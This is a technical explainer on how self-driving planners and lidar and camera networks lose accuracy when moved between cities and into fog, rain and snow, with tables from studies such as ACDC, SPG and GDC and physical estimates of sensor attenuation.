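Pittsburgh is about two degrees of latitude south of Boston. The two cities have similar sun and seasons, leafless trees in winter, and traffic on the same side of the road. Despite the similar climate and light, Boston's planner scored 53.6 in Pittsburgh, while the all-city planner scored 75.7. The planner from Las Vegas, a desert city, did slightly better there than Boston's and had six times as much training data. In this table, hours of driving seem to matter more than similarity between cities.

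The results are similar for a version of the planner without lidar, with a gap of 22.9 points in Singapore and 23.5 in Pittsburgh. The tropical city does not stand out in either version, although Singapore's test set has only 13 scenes and these are again single runs.

The encoders pretrained on nuScenes had mixed results. Without lidar, the most consistent one, MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, raised the average score in unfamiliar cities by 3 to 5 points. With lidar and training in Singapore, all twelve variants pretrained on nuScenes scored 5 to 23 points lower in the American cities than the ordinary supervised encoder. Such large drops with a second sensor suggest that pretraining had not made the encoders robust to changes in appearance between cities.

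Naeinian and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each model once, covered few cities and did not separate the effects of weather, lighting or season from those of the change of place. The last limit matters most for sun and vegetation, because even a repeatable drop between Boston and Singapore would not show how much of the drop either one caused.

### Three districts under the same sun

The L2 error of the Boston-trained SparseDrive in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* roughly doubled in Singapore, while that of LAW with its supervised encoder grew nearly tenfold. The streets, sensors and light were the same for both planners, so the size of the drop depends at least as much on the planner as on the cities.

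Singapore also differs from one district to the next:

| Place | L2 error | Collision rate | L2 error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m |

Holland Village and Queenstown are adjacent, so they share a climate and have the same sun elevation at any given moment. Yet the collision rate in Holland Village is five times that in Queenstown, and the errors differ by 0.26 metres, more than half of the increase in error from Boston to One-North. Recording times or tree cover might explain part of this gap, but latitude can't. Narrower streets, slower traffic or more parked cars are at least as plausible.

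The adaptation in the last column happens while the car drives and uses no human labels. It changes about 7,700 of the network's 86 million parameters, and those 7,700 rescale or shift features inside the network. This kind of correction is well suited to a change in the overall look of the images, and it recovered between 10 and 36 per cent of the gap to Boston. That recovery may not come from correcting for appearance, because the method also compares each earlier plan with where the car then went, and could just as well be correcting a tendency to drive too fast for Singapore.

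The same study altered images artificially, which gives a rough idea of the effect of light alone. Its strongest brightness setting raised L2 error by 3 to 32 per cent in five planners trained on both cities. The move to Singapore raised SparseDrive's L2 error by 74 to 116 per cent. The comparison is loose because SparseDrive isn't among those five planners and a uniform change in brightness is milder than a low sun in the windscreen.

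A closer comparison uses the Boston-trained SparseDrive itself, on the small share of Singapore scenes with the most intense interaction between road users. Its L2 error there was 0.84 metres on ordinary images and 0.81 on artificially brightened ones. Artificial snow raised it to 0.93, but Singapore has no snow. L2 error barely reflected how dangerous these scenes were for the planner. The collision rate on ordinary images was 1.15 per cent, more than double the rate in the worst of the three districts, although the L2 error was lower than in any of them.

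### The same trip with the planners retrained

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested two planners in both directions, Boston to Singapore and Singapore to Boston, and then trained each planner further in its new city. The retrained planners provide a reference for measuring the drop, though a generous one, because they have learned from both cities. The table compares these results with LAW's, which use a planner trained only in the target city as the reference.

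| Planner | Boston to Singapore | Reference | Ratio | Singapore to Boston | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW, supervised encoder | 5.86 m | 0.87 m | 6.7 | 1.11 m | 0.60 m | 1.9 |
| SparseDrive-S | 0.90 m | 0.54 m | 1.7 | 1.01 m | 0.67 m | 1.5 |
| VAD-T | 1.25 m | 1.19 m | 1.04 | 1.16 m | 1.11 m | 1.05 |

The imbalance between the two directions of transfer has almost disappeared. SparseDrive did slightly worse moving from Singapore to Boston than the other way, so there is no general rule that planners trained in right-hand traffic transfer badly. The two SparseDrive experiments also disagree. Yasarla and colleagues report an error of 0.90 metres for Singapore as a whole, which is lower than in any of the three districts above. Differences in training or scoring must explain this discrepancy, which is nearly as large as some of the effects researchers hope to measure.

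VAD-T appears to have lost almost nothing in how closely its paths matched the human driver's, but its collision rate in Singapore was 0.43 per cent before retraining and 0.26 per cent after.

RoCA bears on the question of appearance because it is a training method that neither restyles images nor adds new ones. It builds a library of 7,168 example paths, each tied to a learned summary of a driving situation. For a new scene, it blends the paths whose summaries are most similar and trains the planner to produce a path closer to the blend. Without data from the target city, this cut SparseDrive's error by about 12 per cent in each direction between Boston and Singapore, compared with 3 per cent in ordinary tests on both cities together. Part of the performance drop can therefore be reduced at the step where a planner turns its summary of a scene into a path, although this doesn't show where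 the drop originates. Yasarla and colleagues point out that unfamiliar lighting can change the summary slightly, and that a fragile planner may respond with a completely different path.

After its basic method, RoCA tests two ways of training the planner on data from the target city, and comparing them comes close to separating how a city looks from how people drive in it. In the first, the planner trains on local images without human paths, using RoCA's own predictions as the answers. In the second, it is given the human paths as well. For SparseDrive in Singapore, the error was 0.79 metres with no local data, 0.71 with local images, and 0.49 with local images and human paths. The images alone brought 27 per cent of the total improvement.

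That share varies too much to be a useful estimate of how much performance drops because a city looks unfamiliar. The images contributed 53 per cent for SparseDrive in Boston, while for VAD-T they contributed 66 per cent in Singapore and 47 per cent in Boston. The effects of images and human paths are also hard to separate, since images of a city show its junctions, and a planner learns from human paths which parts of an image to rely on.

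Yasarla and colleagues also darkened the images artificially and applied the same remedy, further training with human paths. This comes closest to a direct comparison of light and place, because the planner and the remedy are the same. For SparseDrive, retraining on dark images lowered the L2 error from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, a gain of 5 per cent. Retraining in Singapore lowered it from 0.904 to 0.544 metres, a gain of 40 per cent. The darkened images lack headlights and glare, and SparseDrive also receives the car's own motion as an input, which darkness does not affect. However, a change of city does not affect that input either, and the percentage gain from retraining was still eight times as large in Singapore.

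## Cities with frequent fog and rain

Yasarla and colleagues darkened images artificially, which changes every part of an image by the same factor. Fog affects distant objects far more than near ones, and rain acts mainly by coating surfaces with water. Adjusting the brightness of the whole image corrects neither effect, so a network trained in a dry, clear city needs another way to handle them.

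### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets, typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across. They scatter away some of the light that travels from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera from the side. If an object has brightness $J$ up close and thick fog has brightness $A$, then at distance $d$ the camera records

$$I(d) = J\,e^{-\alpha d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\alpha d})$$

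where $\alpha$ is the extinction coefficient from the lidar equation. The object differs from the fog around it by $(J - A)\,e^{-\alpha d}$, so its contrast shrinks by the same fraction with every metre.

Visibility $V$ is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast drops to 5 per cent, so $\alpha$ is about $3/V$. *GDC* (Du, Zelek and colleagues, 2026), a method of training lidar networks for bad weather, uses a relation of this form to simulate fog of a chosen visibility.

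A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo shrinks by $e^{-2\alpha d}$. With a visibility of 100 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.03 per metre:

| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar echo left, relative to clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The table is based on the assumption that fog weakens infrared about as much as visible light, which is roughly true because the droplets are much larger than either wavelength. It doesn't show that lidar is the worse sensor in fog, because at short range a lidar receives a stronger signal than it needs. If a lidar can just detect a pale board 200 metres away in clear air, the echo from the same board at 50 metres would be 16 times the minimum it needs. Fog cuts that to 0.8 times the minimum, so the lidar's range drops to about 48 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs under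 30 metres to stop on a dry road, so fog like this is a bigger problem on fast roads than in city streets.

Fog also reduces the difference in lidar range between pale and dark surfaces. In clear air, the same lidar would have a range of 47 metres for a board that reflects 5 per cent of the light and 200 metres for one that reflects 90 per cent. In the fog, these distances fall to about 23 and 48 metres. Differences in paint and cladding between two cities should therefore affect lidar range less in fog than in clear air.

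Some of the scattered light returns to the lidar, which can register it as a solid object. The false point lies in the direction of the pulse but too close to the car. Du and colleagues simulate this by moving some of a scan's points towards the sensor and adding others in mid-air, mostly at short range. In fog, a lidar records fewer points on distant cars and more points in empty air.

### Rain

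Rain usually blocks much less light than fog, because a raindrop one millimetre across holds as much water as a million fog droplets but blocks only a hundredth as much light as they do. Rain affects lidar more by wetting the road. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters a laser pulse in all directions, including back to the car. A film of water fills the texture and acts partly as a mirror. A pulse from a lidar two metres up meets the road 30 metres ahead at an angle of only 4 degrees, so most of the mirrored light continues forward and the lidar may not detect the road there.

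A wet road can reflect a lidar pulse onto a vehicle, and the pulse can return by the same route. The lidar calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it places a door handle that is 0.8 metres above the road 0.8 metres below it. Du and colleagues add such mirror images to their simulated scans, most of them in rain. In camera images, reflections of brake lights, traffic lights and bright sky on the wet road can hide lane markings.

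Vehicles throw up spray, and the spray behind a lorry can reflect enough laser light to look like a solid object. Drops on a lens or windscreen bend light and blur patches of the image. These effects depend on traffic speed, drainage and where the camera sits, so the same rainfall can produce different recordings in two cities.

### German streets, Swiss weather

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 images of Swiss roads, divided about equally between fog, rain, night and snow. They drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match every image with a clear one of the same place. The dataset uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, a set of daytime, good-weather street images mostly from German cities. Researchers can therefore train a network on Cityscapes and test it directly on ACDC.

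The table compares Cityscapes-trained networks with networks of the same design trained on all four ACDC conditions. The scores are mIoU on the ACDC test images:

| Network | Trained on | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 52.6 | 29.0 | 43.3 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 33.5 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 40.2 |
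| DeepLabv2 | ACDC | 54.5 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 44.8 | 20.6 | 35.1 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 77.7 | 65.3 | 76.3 |

The transfer drop is 19 to 36 points in fog and 15 to 33 in rain. Night is harder than fog or rain for three of the four designs.

A model that outscores another on the dataset it was trained on can score lower in bad weather. HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4 on that dataset, and the older DeepLabv2 scores 65.1, but over the whole of ACDC HRNet scores 35.3 and DeepLabv2 scores 38.0. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images to its training did not lower its score in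 good weather.

Both networks were also trained on ACDC, so their losses can be split into difficulty and transfer as described earlier. HRNet loses 45.1 points between Cityscapes and ACDC. Training on ACDC reduces the loss to 5.4 points, which reflect difficulty, and the other 39.7 are transfer drop. DeepLabv2 loses 27.1 points, 9.8 from difficulty and 17.3 from transfer. Most of the loss therefore comes from images that look unfamiliar rather than from information the weather has destroyed.

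The labelling supports this. Annotators first labelled each bad-weather image on its own and left blank whatever they couldn't identify. They then used the matching clear-weather image and the video to fill in and correct the labels. Counting every pixel that needed this help as correct raises the score of a DeepLabv3+ model trained on that condition by only 4.4 points in fog and 1.5 in rain, compared with 7.9 at night.

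### How much of the ACDC drop is weather

Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location is not a factor in these results, because both datasets come from central Europe. Scoring a Cityscapes model on the clear-weather partner images would test this, since a low score there would have to come from the new place or the new camera. But the test isn't possible with the 2021 release, which has labels only for the bad-weather images.

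One reason to doubt the argument is that ACDC's recordings include motorways and countryside, while Cityscapes is urban. Another is that ACDC's camera, a GoPro, sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also chose complex scenes and kept only stretches with intense weather.

Their own results provide an indirect check. They trained DeepLabv3+ separately on 400 images from each Swiss condition and tested each trained model on the other conditions. The weather differs between training and testing, while the country, camera model and labelling stay the same.

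| Trained on | Tested in fog | Tested in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear day | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Swiss fog | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Swiss rain | 65.2 | 73.5 |
| Swiss snow | 59.2 | 69.3 |
| Swiss night | 58.5 | 55.6 |

The network trained only on Swiss roads at night scored 10 points lower in fog than the one trained in fog. The network trained on mostly German streets in daylight scored 23 points lower, although it had seven times as many training images. A foggy day surely looks more like a clear day than like night, so weather alone is unlikely to explain why the daylight network did worse. Perhaps training on night images helps a network cope with low contrast, including in fog. If not, much of the 23-point drop must come from differences in the camera, the roads or how annotators drew the labels.

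*IDD-AW* (2023) presents a dataset of Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light. It reports that a network trained on ordinary Indian road images scored over 10 points lower on this dataset than one trained on those conditions. Networks trained on Cityscapes or ACDC scored almost 20 points lower. Training on Indian images in ordinary weather therefore worked better than training on ACDC's bad-weather images from another country, though the ordinary Indian dataset is also larger than ACDC, which may account for some of its lead.

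### Which objects suffer

Part of the drop in fog comes from classes that matter little for driving. Training on foggy images raised the Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv2's score in fog from 26.8 to 81.2 for buildings and from 31.3 to 96.7 for sky. These two classes account for a third of the improvement in mIoU. The score for cars rose much less, from 65.0 to 73.5.

People were hard to label in fog even with the right training, which raised the score for people from 17.6 to only 35.2 out of 100. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low scores for people and bicycles in fog to size, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and fog removes most of their contrast. New training data can't restore a pedestrian who has faded into the background, though it can teach a network that a grey area above the road is a building.

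In rain, the ground changes most. *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) gives class scores for a newer Cityscapes-trained network before any adaptation to bad weather. Buildings score 89.5 in rain and 73.1 in fog, but pavements score 46.7 in rain and 60.7 in fog. DeepLabv3+ networks trained separately on rain and fog both scored 77.4 for pavement, so pavements aren't inherently harder to recognise in rain than in fog. A network that has learned the colour and texture of dry paving seems to mistake wet paving for something else.

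Fourier domain adaptation gives the training images the broad colours and brightness of the target images and needs no labels from the target. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, it recovered 67 per cent of DeepLabv2's performance drop in rain but 32 per cent in fog. A likely reason is that rain changes a scene's appearance fairly evenly, whereas the effect of fog depends on each object's distance, which an overall change in colour and brightness can't reproduce.

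### Newer networks on ACDC

Newer designs have reduced the drop without any training in bad weather. The 2023 network, trained only on Cityscapes, scores 60.7 overall in fog and 64.3 in rain, about 14 and 12 points above the best Cityscapes-trained networks of 2021. It still scores 14 and 13 points below the HRNet trained on ACDC. The transfer drop is probably somewhat larger than this gap, since the newer design would also do better if it were trained on ACDC.

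*LiDSeg* (2026) finds fog to be the easiest of the four conditions for its networks, which were pretrained on Cityscapes images with artificial fog and then trained on ACDC. The pretraining may have helped, since every network in 2021 did better in rain than in fog. Night remains the hardest condition for the LiDSeg networks, at 54.9 to 56.0 mIoU, and several of the 2021 networks scored at least as high on the test images.

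Rain was also a milder problem than darkness in *Ithaca365* (2022), which repeats one route through Ithaca, New York, in different weather. The networks had to mark the road, including parts hidden behind other objects, and those that had not trained in snow or at night did worst in those two conditions. The differences between conditions became clear only when the researchers scored near and distant road separately, since an average over all distances can hide a loss concentrated far from the car.

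### Kirkland, a wet suburb

In the camera datasets, rain reduces performance less than fog or darkness does, but it can severely affect lidar. The robotaxi company Waymo released a main dataset recorded mostly in California and Arizona and a smaller one from Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle. Rain was falling in about 98 per cent of the Kirkland lidar frames and in under 1 per cent of those in the main dataset. Moving a detector from one dataset to the other therefore changes both the location and how often it rains.

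Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, trained a detector called PointPillars on the main dataset and tested it in both places. They also collected the few dry frames from Kirkland:

| Test recordings | Missing points per frame | Points per vehicle | AP for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rain | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

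A full lidar frame has about 164,000 points. In rainy Kirkland, nearly twice as many points were missing as in the main dataset, vehicles had 27 per cent fewer points, and average precision (AP) was 21.8 percentage points lower. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in vehicle size between the datasets, which rules that out as the explanation.

The dry frames suggest that the change of place lowered performance by half a point and the rain lowered it by over 21. They are weak evidence about places, though, because there are so few of them. Kirkland has about 19,700 frames in 100 recordings, so the 2 per cent without rain amount to some 400 frames, or two recordings of about 20 seconds each. If those happened to be on easy streets, they could hide a real difference between Kirkland and California. The point counts are more convincing, because dry frames from the two places have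 almost the same number of points per vehicle at every distance, and so do rainy frames from different parts of the Kirkland data.

The loss grows with distance, as expected if rain weakens the echoes. In a second set of runs, with slightly different starting scores, the detector kept 75 per cent of its AP for vehicles within 30 metres, 46 per cent between 30 and 50 metres, and 27 per cent beyond 50 metres.

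The study has no detector trained in Kirkland, so it doesn't show how much of the drop there comes from transfer. A car with fewer points is harder for any detector to find, even one trained in rain. On ACDC, by contrast, retraining recovered most of the loss.

### Filling in the missing points

Xu and colleagues tried to repair the point cloud before detection. Their method, semantic point generation (SPG), divides the space around the car into small cells. A network estimates the probability that each cell in or near the recorded points lies inside a road user. If the probability is high enough, SPG adds an artificial point there, up to 8,000 per frame. To teach the network to fill gaps, they hid a quarter of the occupied cells during training. They used no data from Kirkland.

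| Detector and class | Main dataset | Kirkland | Main dataset with SPG | Kirkland with SPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, vehicles | 57.3 | 34.7 | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| PV-RCNN, vehicles | 74.0 | 55.2 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PointPillars, pedestrians | 55.2 | 20.7 | 56.1 | 23.7 |
| PV-RCNN, pedestrians | 65.3 | 24.5 | 66.9 | 30.8 |

SPG raised PointPillars' AP for vehicles in Kirkland by 6.9 points, equal to 31 per cent of the drop from the main dataset. But it also added 5.2 points in the main dataset, which is mostly dry, so the gap only shrank from 22.6 to 20.9 points. Most of the benefit comes from completing vehicles that lidar records only partly in any weather. SPG's gain for pedestrians with PV-RCNN looks more specific to Kirkland, with 6.4 points there and 1.6 in the main dataset.

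Randomly removing 17 per cent of the lidar points during training, to match the number in Kirkland, raised PointPillars' average precision (AP) for vehicles by only 0.8 percentage points. Rain leaves irregular holes, often where a surface reflects poorly, and random removal does not reproduce them. Combining five successive frames raised AP by 3.9 percentage points, less than SPG did, even though it supplied five times as many real measurements.

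AP fell more for pedestrians than for vehicles with both detectors. PV-RCNN kept 75 per cent of its AP for vehicles and 37 per cent for pedestrians. A person returns fewer lidar points than a vehicle and so has fewer to lose, and umbrellas and hoods may also change people's outlines in the rain. Without a pedestrian score from dry days in Kirkland, these effects cannot be separated from differences in where people walk there.

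### Labelling lidar points in real bad weather

SemanticSTF is a set of 2,076 lidar scans from real fog, rain and snow, with every point labeled. Du and colleagues trained networks on SemanticKITTI, which has 43,552 clear-weather scans from Germany, and tested them on SemanticSTF without using any of it in training. The table gives mIoU for a plain network, WADG (an earlier method by Du and two colleagues) and GDC.

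| Method | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| WADG | 39.5 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| GDC | 40.7 | 33.8 | 37.3 | 34.5 | 38.6 |

GDC trains the network on two versions of every clear scan. One is almost unchanged, and the other has simulated weather, with missing stretches, false droplet points and mirror images. The method blends each point's internal features with those of its neighbours, then penalises the network when the results for the same point differ between the two versions. It scores 38.6, which is 14 points better than the plain network.

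All three methods score higher in dense fog than in light fog, partly because the dense-fog scans contain no bicycles or motorcycles. The plain network scores zero on both classes in light fog. Without them, its light-fog score would be 29.1, almost the same as in dense fog.

The other reason is that this score covers only the points that came back. If no echo from a distant car gets through the fog, the car has no points to label, so missing it doesn't lower the score. In a detection test like Kirkland's, the same car would count as a miss. Labelling scores can therefore make dense fog look harmless to a lidar even when it has shortened the lidar's range.

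People are again the exception. GDC scores 63.2 for people in rain and 49.4 in light fog, but only 6.7 in dense fog. None of the methods that Du and colleagues compared reaches 10 for people in dense fog. The dense-fog scans may contain few people, which would make these scores unstable, but they agree with the low scores for pedestrians in ACDC's foggy images.

The plain network's score of 24.4 does not measure the effect of bad weather alone, because SemanticSTF was also recorded on different roads from SemanticKITTI. Du and colleagues give no score for clear scans from those roads or for a network trained on them. They note that they tested only one pair of datasets and that results might differ with other sensors and places.

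### San Francisco

San Francisco has fog mainly in summer, when wind carries it in from the cold Pacific, often in the evening and morning. It reaches the western districts much more often than the eastern ones. Sometimes it is a low cloud that covers the hilltops and leaves the streets below grey but clear. A survey car that drove only on autumn afternoons, or only downtown, could record weeks of traffic with hardly any fog.

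Even severe fog has little effect on a detector's yearly average AP. If dense fog covers a city for 2 per cent of its driving hours and lowers AP by 20 points in those hours, the yearly average falls by roughly 0.4 points. A difference in vehicle size that lowers AP by 1 point in every hour has a larger effect. As with glare, the average understates the danger, and fog affects every car on the road at once.

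Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in San Francisco and states in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system handles the city's fog and rain and can also drive in snowy Denver. The system uses cameras, lidar and radar, which Waymo describes as complementary in bad weather. Radar is the most useful addition in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are hundreds of times the width of a droplet and pass through with little loss, but it gives a much coarser picture than lidar. Tesla's cars use only cameras, and NHTSA is investigating them over crashes in glare, fog and dust.

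Waymo's sensors have heating elements and an automatic cleaning system to keep them clear, so the car does not have to pull over. These remove drops and dirt from the sensors, but they cannot clear the fog between a sensor and a pedestrian.

The post gives no figures for driving in fog, such as miles driven, detection distances or how often cars stop. Such figures from San Francisco would not test transfer anyway, because Waymo has driven there for years and can train on the local fog. The closest equivalent in the ACDC results is the network trained on foggy images, which did far better than the one trained on Cityscapes. Waymo also sets guidelines for when its cars operate, based on local conditions. If the cars stay parked in the densest fog, their safety record will not include the conditions in which the sensors perform worst.

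## Cities with snow

Unlike fog, which lifts within hours and leaves the streets unchanged, snow can lie for weeks. It covers road markings, narrows lanes and changes how people drive, so it is only partly an appearance shift. Snow also affects sensors in several ways that need different remedies, such as software that deletes false lidar points and a heater behind the lens.

### Flakes in the air

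A snowflake close to a lidar can return as much light as a car much farther away, in which case the lidar records a point in mid-air. If a laser beam is 3 centimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres and hits a flake 5 millimetres across, the flake covers about 3 per cent of the beam. If the flake reflects as well as snow on the ground, its echo is about as strong as that of a surface 50 metres away that fills the beam and reflects half the light.

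These false points cluster near the sensor. The echo from a wall weakens with the square of the distance, because the wall always fills the beam. A flake doesn't, and the share of the beam it covers also shrinks with the square of the distance, so

$$P_{flake}(R) \propto \frac{1}{R^2} \cdot \frac{1}{R^2} = \frac{1}{R^4}$$

A snowflake 20 metres from a lidar returns a sixteenth as much light as it would at 10 metres. Flakes farther out rarely produce separate points, but together they dim distant objects as a thin fog would. In a camera image, flakes near the lens appear as pale streaks, and distant ones merge into a haze.

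Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, counted the false points caused by snowflakes in two winter datasets: WADS-3D, from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), from the area around Waterloo, Ontario. Their filter treats points that are both isolated and dim as snowflakes. Snowflakes made up 9 per cent of the points in WADS-3D on average and 28 per cent in the worst scan. In CADC, the average was 6.7 per cent and the maximum was 21 per cent.

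### Snow on the ground

Fresh snow reflects 80 to 90 per cent of visible light, while dry asphalt reflects around 10 per cent. A camera therefore shortens its exposure on a snowy street, which brings the signal from a dark car or a person in a dark coat closer to the sensor's noise level.

Lane markings lose their contrast well before snow buries them. White paint that reflects 60 per cent of the light has a contrast of 0.71 against dry asphalt. Next to snow that reflects 85 per cent, the contrast is only 0.17, and the paint is darker than the snow. An overcast sky also removes shadows, so the edge of a snowbank can be almost invisible.

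Much of the information survives, at least in daylight, since training on the Swiss ACDC images more than doubled HRNet's score in snow.

A lidar can detect a kerb as a step of 10 to 15 centimetres, but snow fills the step and a plough may build a new one a metre further into the road. These changes can also mislead a system that locates itself by comparing lidar scans with a stored map. Buildings and poles stay where they were, so the error depends on how heavily the system relies on the road surface and its edges.

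### Two lidar wavelengths

Many car lidars use infrared lasers with a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, and some use 1550. Snow reflects light strongly at 905 nanometres but very little at 1550.

Snow is a heap of ice grains, typically between a tenth of a millimetre and a millimetre across. Light that enters it passes through many grains before it comes out again, and each grain absorbs a little. At 905 nanometres, light has to travel 15 to 20 centimetres through solid ice to lose 63 per cent of its power. At 1550 it loses as much in about 0.3 millimetres, roughly the width of one grain. A common approximation for the reflectance of deep snow is

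$$\rho \approx e^{-3.6\sqrt{\kappa d}}$$

where $d$ is the diameter of the grains and $\kappa$ is the absorption coefficient of ice, about 6 per metre at 905 nanometres and 3,500 per metre at 1550. With grains of 0.2 millimetres, snow reflects 88 per cent of the light at 905 and about 5 per cent at 1550. The second figure is rough, because the formula assumes weak absorption. Old snow has larger grains and is darker at both wavelengths. Grains of 1 millimetre reflect 76 per cent at 905 and very little at 1550.

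With equal laser power and equally sensitive detectors, a 905-nanometre lidar would detect a snowbank from about four times as far away as a 1550-nanometre one. In practice, the power is not equal, because safety limits allow much stronger pulses at 1550 nanometres, where the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina. If a 1550-nanometre lidar has a range of 250 metres for a board that reflects 10 per cent of the light, its range for a snowbank that reflects 5 per cent is nearly 180 metres. The road is harder to detect, because the pulse meets it at a shallow angle and little light comes back.

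Snow therefore makes the road and the cars it covers brighter than in summer to a 905-nanometre lidar, but darker to a 1550-nanometre one. At 1550 nanometres, a clean car also stands out against the snow. A network trained on lidar intensity in a warm city would need to relearn different things depending on the laser. Falling flakes also reflect less at 1550 nanometres, although the stronger pulse cancels part of that advantage.

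### Ice on the sensor and steam from exhausts

Slush from other vehicles can freeze onto a sensor. A clear layer of ice 1 millimetre thick absorbs about 1 per cent of a lidar pulse's light over its round trip at 905 nanometres, and more than 99 per cent at 1550 nanometres. At 905 nanometres, frost is worse than clear ice because its grains scatter the beam. On a camera, ice blurs or blocks the same part of every frame. Heating the sensor solves these problems by melting the ice and frost, but no training data can replace the view they block.

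Exhaust steam forms in cold air, with or without snow. Burning a litre of petrol produces roughly a litre of water, which leaves the exhaust as vapour. A cubic metre of air can hold about 17 grams of vapour at 20 °C but only about 2.4 grams at −10 °C, so on a cold day much of the vapour condenses into a white cloud behind the car. The cloud can hide brake lights from a camera and reflect enough laser light to look like an obstacle. A filter that deletes isolated lidar points may not remove the cloud, because its droplets are densely packed. Electric cars produce no exhaust, so two equally cold cities can differ in how much steam their traffic produces. None of the experiments below measures the effect of exhaust steam separately.

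### Detectors in real snow

When Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors, AP for cars rose as the snow fell more heavily.

The detectors tested on WADS-3D were trained only on KITTI, a dataset of clear-weather drives around Karlsruhe, Germany. For CADC, the detectors were trained further on half of the 7,000 scans with the snowflakes deleted, then tested on the other half with the flakes left in. The test scans were grouped by their number of flake points, with about the same number of cars in each group. In both datasets, AP was higher in the groups with more snow.

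The cars in those groups had more lidar points on them. Across the groups, the correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC. The WADS-3D cars were not significantly closer in heavy snow, so distance doesn't explain the extra points. Yang and Bos suspect the cause is snow lying on the cars. Clean paint acts partly as a mirror and deflects a pulse that hits it at a shallow angle, whereas snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor. Snow also makes the car bulkier. They found both effects in a separate controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles.

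This benefit may depend on the laser's wavelength. The lidars used for both datasets operate below 1,000 nanometres, where snow reflects strongly. At 1,550 nanometres, a snow-covered car should return less light than a clean one, and the extra points might disappear. The controlled comparison included four wavelengths, but *Beyond the Snowflakes* does not report separate results for each.

Another explanation is that heavy snow happened to fall during drives on streets where cars were easier to detect. The rise in AP is a trend among snowy scans, so it can't show how the detectors would have done on the same streets in clear weather.

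Deleting the snowflakes from the test scans gives a cleaner comparison, because the street, the cars and the sensor stay the same. This raised AP by an average of 6.7 per cent in WADS-3D but made almost no difference in CADC. Yang and Bos attribute the contrast to the heavier snow and finer lidar in WADS-3D. The detectors' training may also explain it. Those tested on CADC had been trained on data from the same sensor and surroundings. For those tested on WADS-3D, the country, the lidar and the snow-covered cars were all new, so the flakes may have hurt their performance more.

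Other comparisons report much larger losses but control for fewer differences. Yang and Bos cite a 2024 analysis by Sun and colleagues, who found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50 per cent in heavy snow. That analysis merged CADC with three other datasets, including Boreas, a set of recordings from Toronto in all seasons. The datasets used different lidars, so some of the loss may come from differences between the sensors.

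*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained the detector PV-RCNN on several 4,000-scan mixtures of data and tested it on CADC. Training on clear scans from KITTI or nuScenes alone gave very poor results for every class. Replacing half of those scans with CADC scans improved the results greatly. But the CADC scans matched the test data in sensor, streets and cars as well as snow, so the improvement cannot be attributed to snow alone. Yang and Bos report that labelled cars in CADC are longer, wider and taller on average than those in KITTI, so a detector moved from KITTI to CADC faces a change in car size as well as in weather.

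One pair of mixtures comes closer to isolating the effect of weather. Both contained 2,000 CADC scans, plus 2,000 others that were clear in one mixture and had artificial snow in the other. The mixture with artificial snow gave better results for all classes. The snow itself must therefore explain some of the loss, unless the gain came from the same software's adjustments for a different sensor.

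CADC+, a 2025 extension of CADC, pairs snowy drives with clear ones to hold the location constant. According to Yang and Bos's summary, CADC+ found that snow causes two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises because snow destroys information, and the second because the network receives data unlike its training data. Only the second is a transfer problem that more winter training could solve.

### Snowbanks and new tracks

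A planner trained in summer has not learned how to drive on a snowy street, even if it has a perfect image of the street. Snowbanks a metre wide on each side narrow a street with two 3.5-metre lanes from 7 metres to 5. Two cars can barely pass, so drivers wait for each other. Where snow hides the lane markings, drivers follow the tracks of earlier cars, which may run down the middle of the road or form three lanes where the map has four.

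Snow changes both the geometry $P(G)$ and the appearance $P(A \mid G)$, so the correct path changes too. A test that compares the same street with and without snow holds the place constant but still mixes all three shifts.

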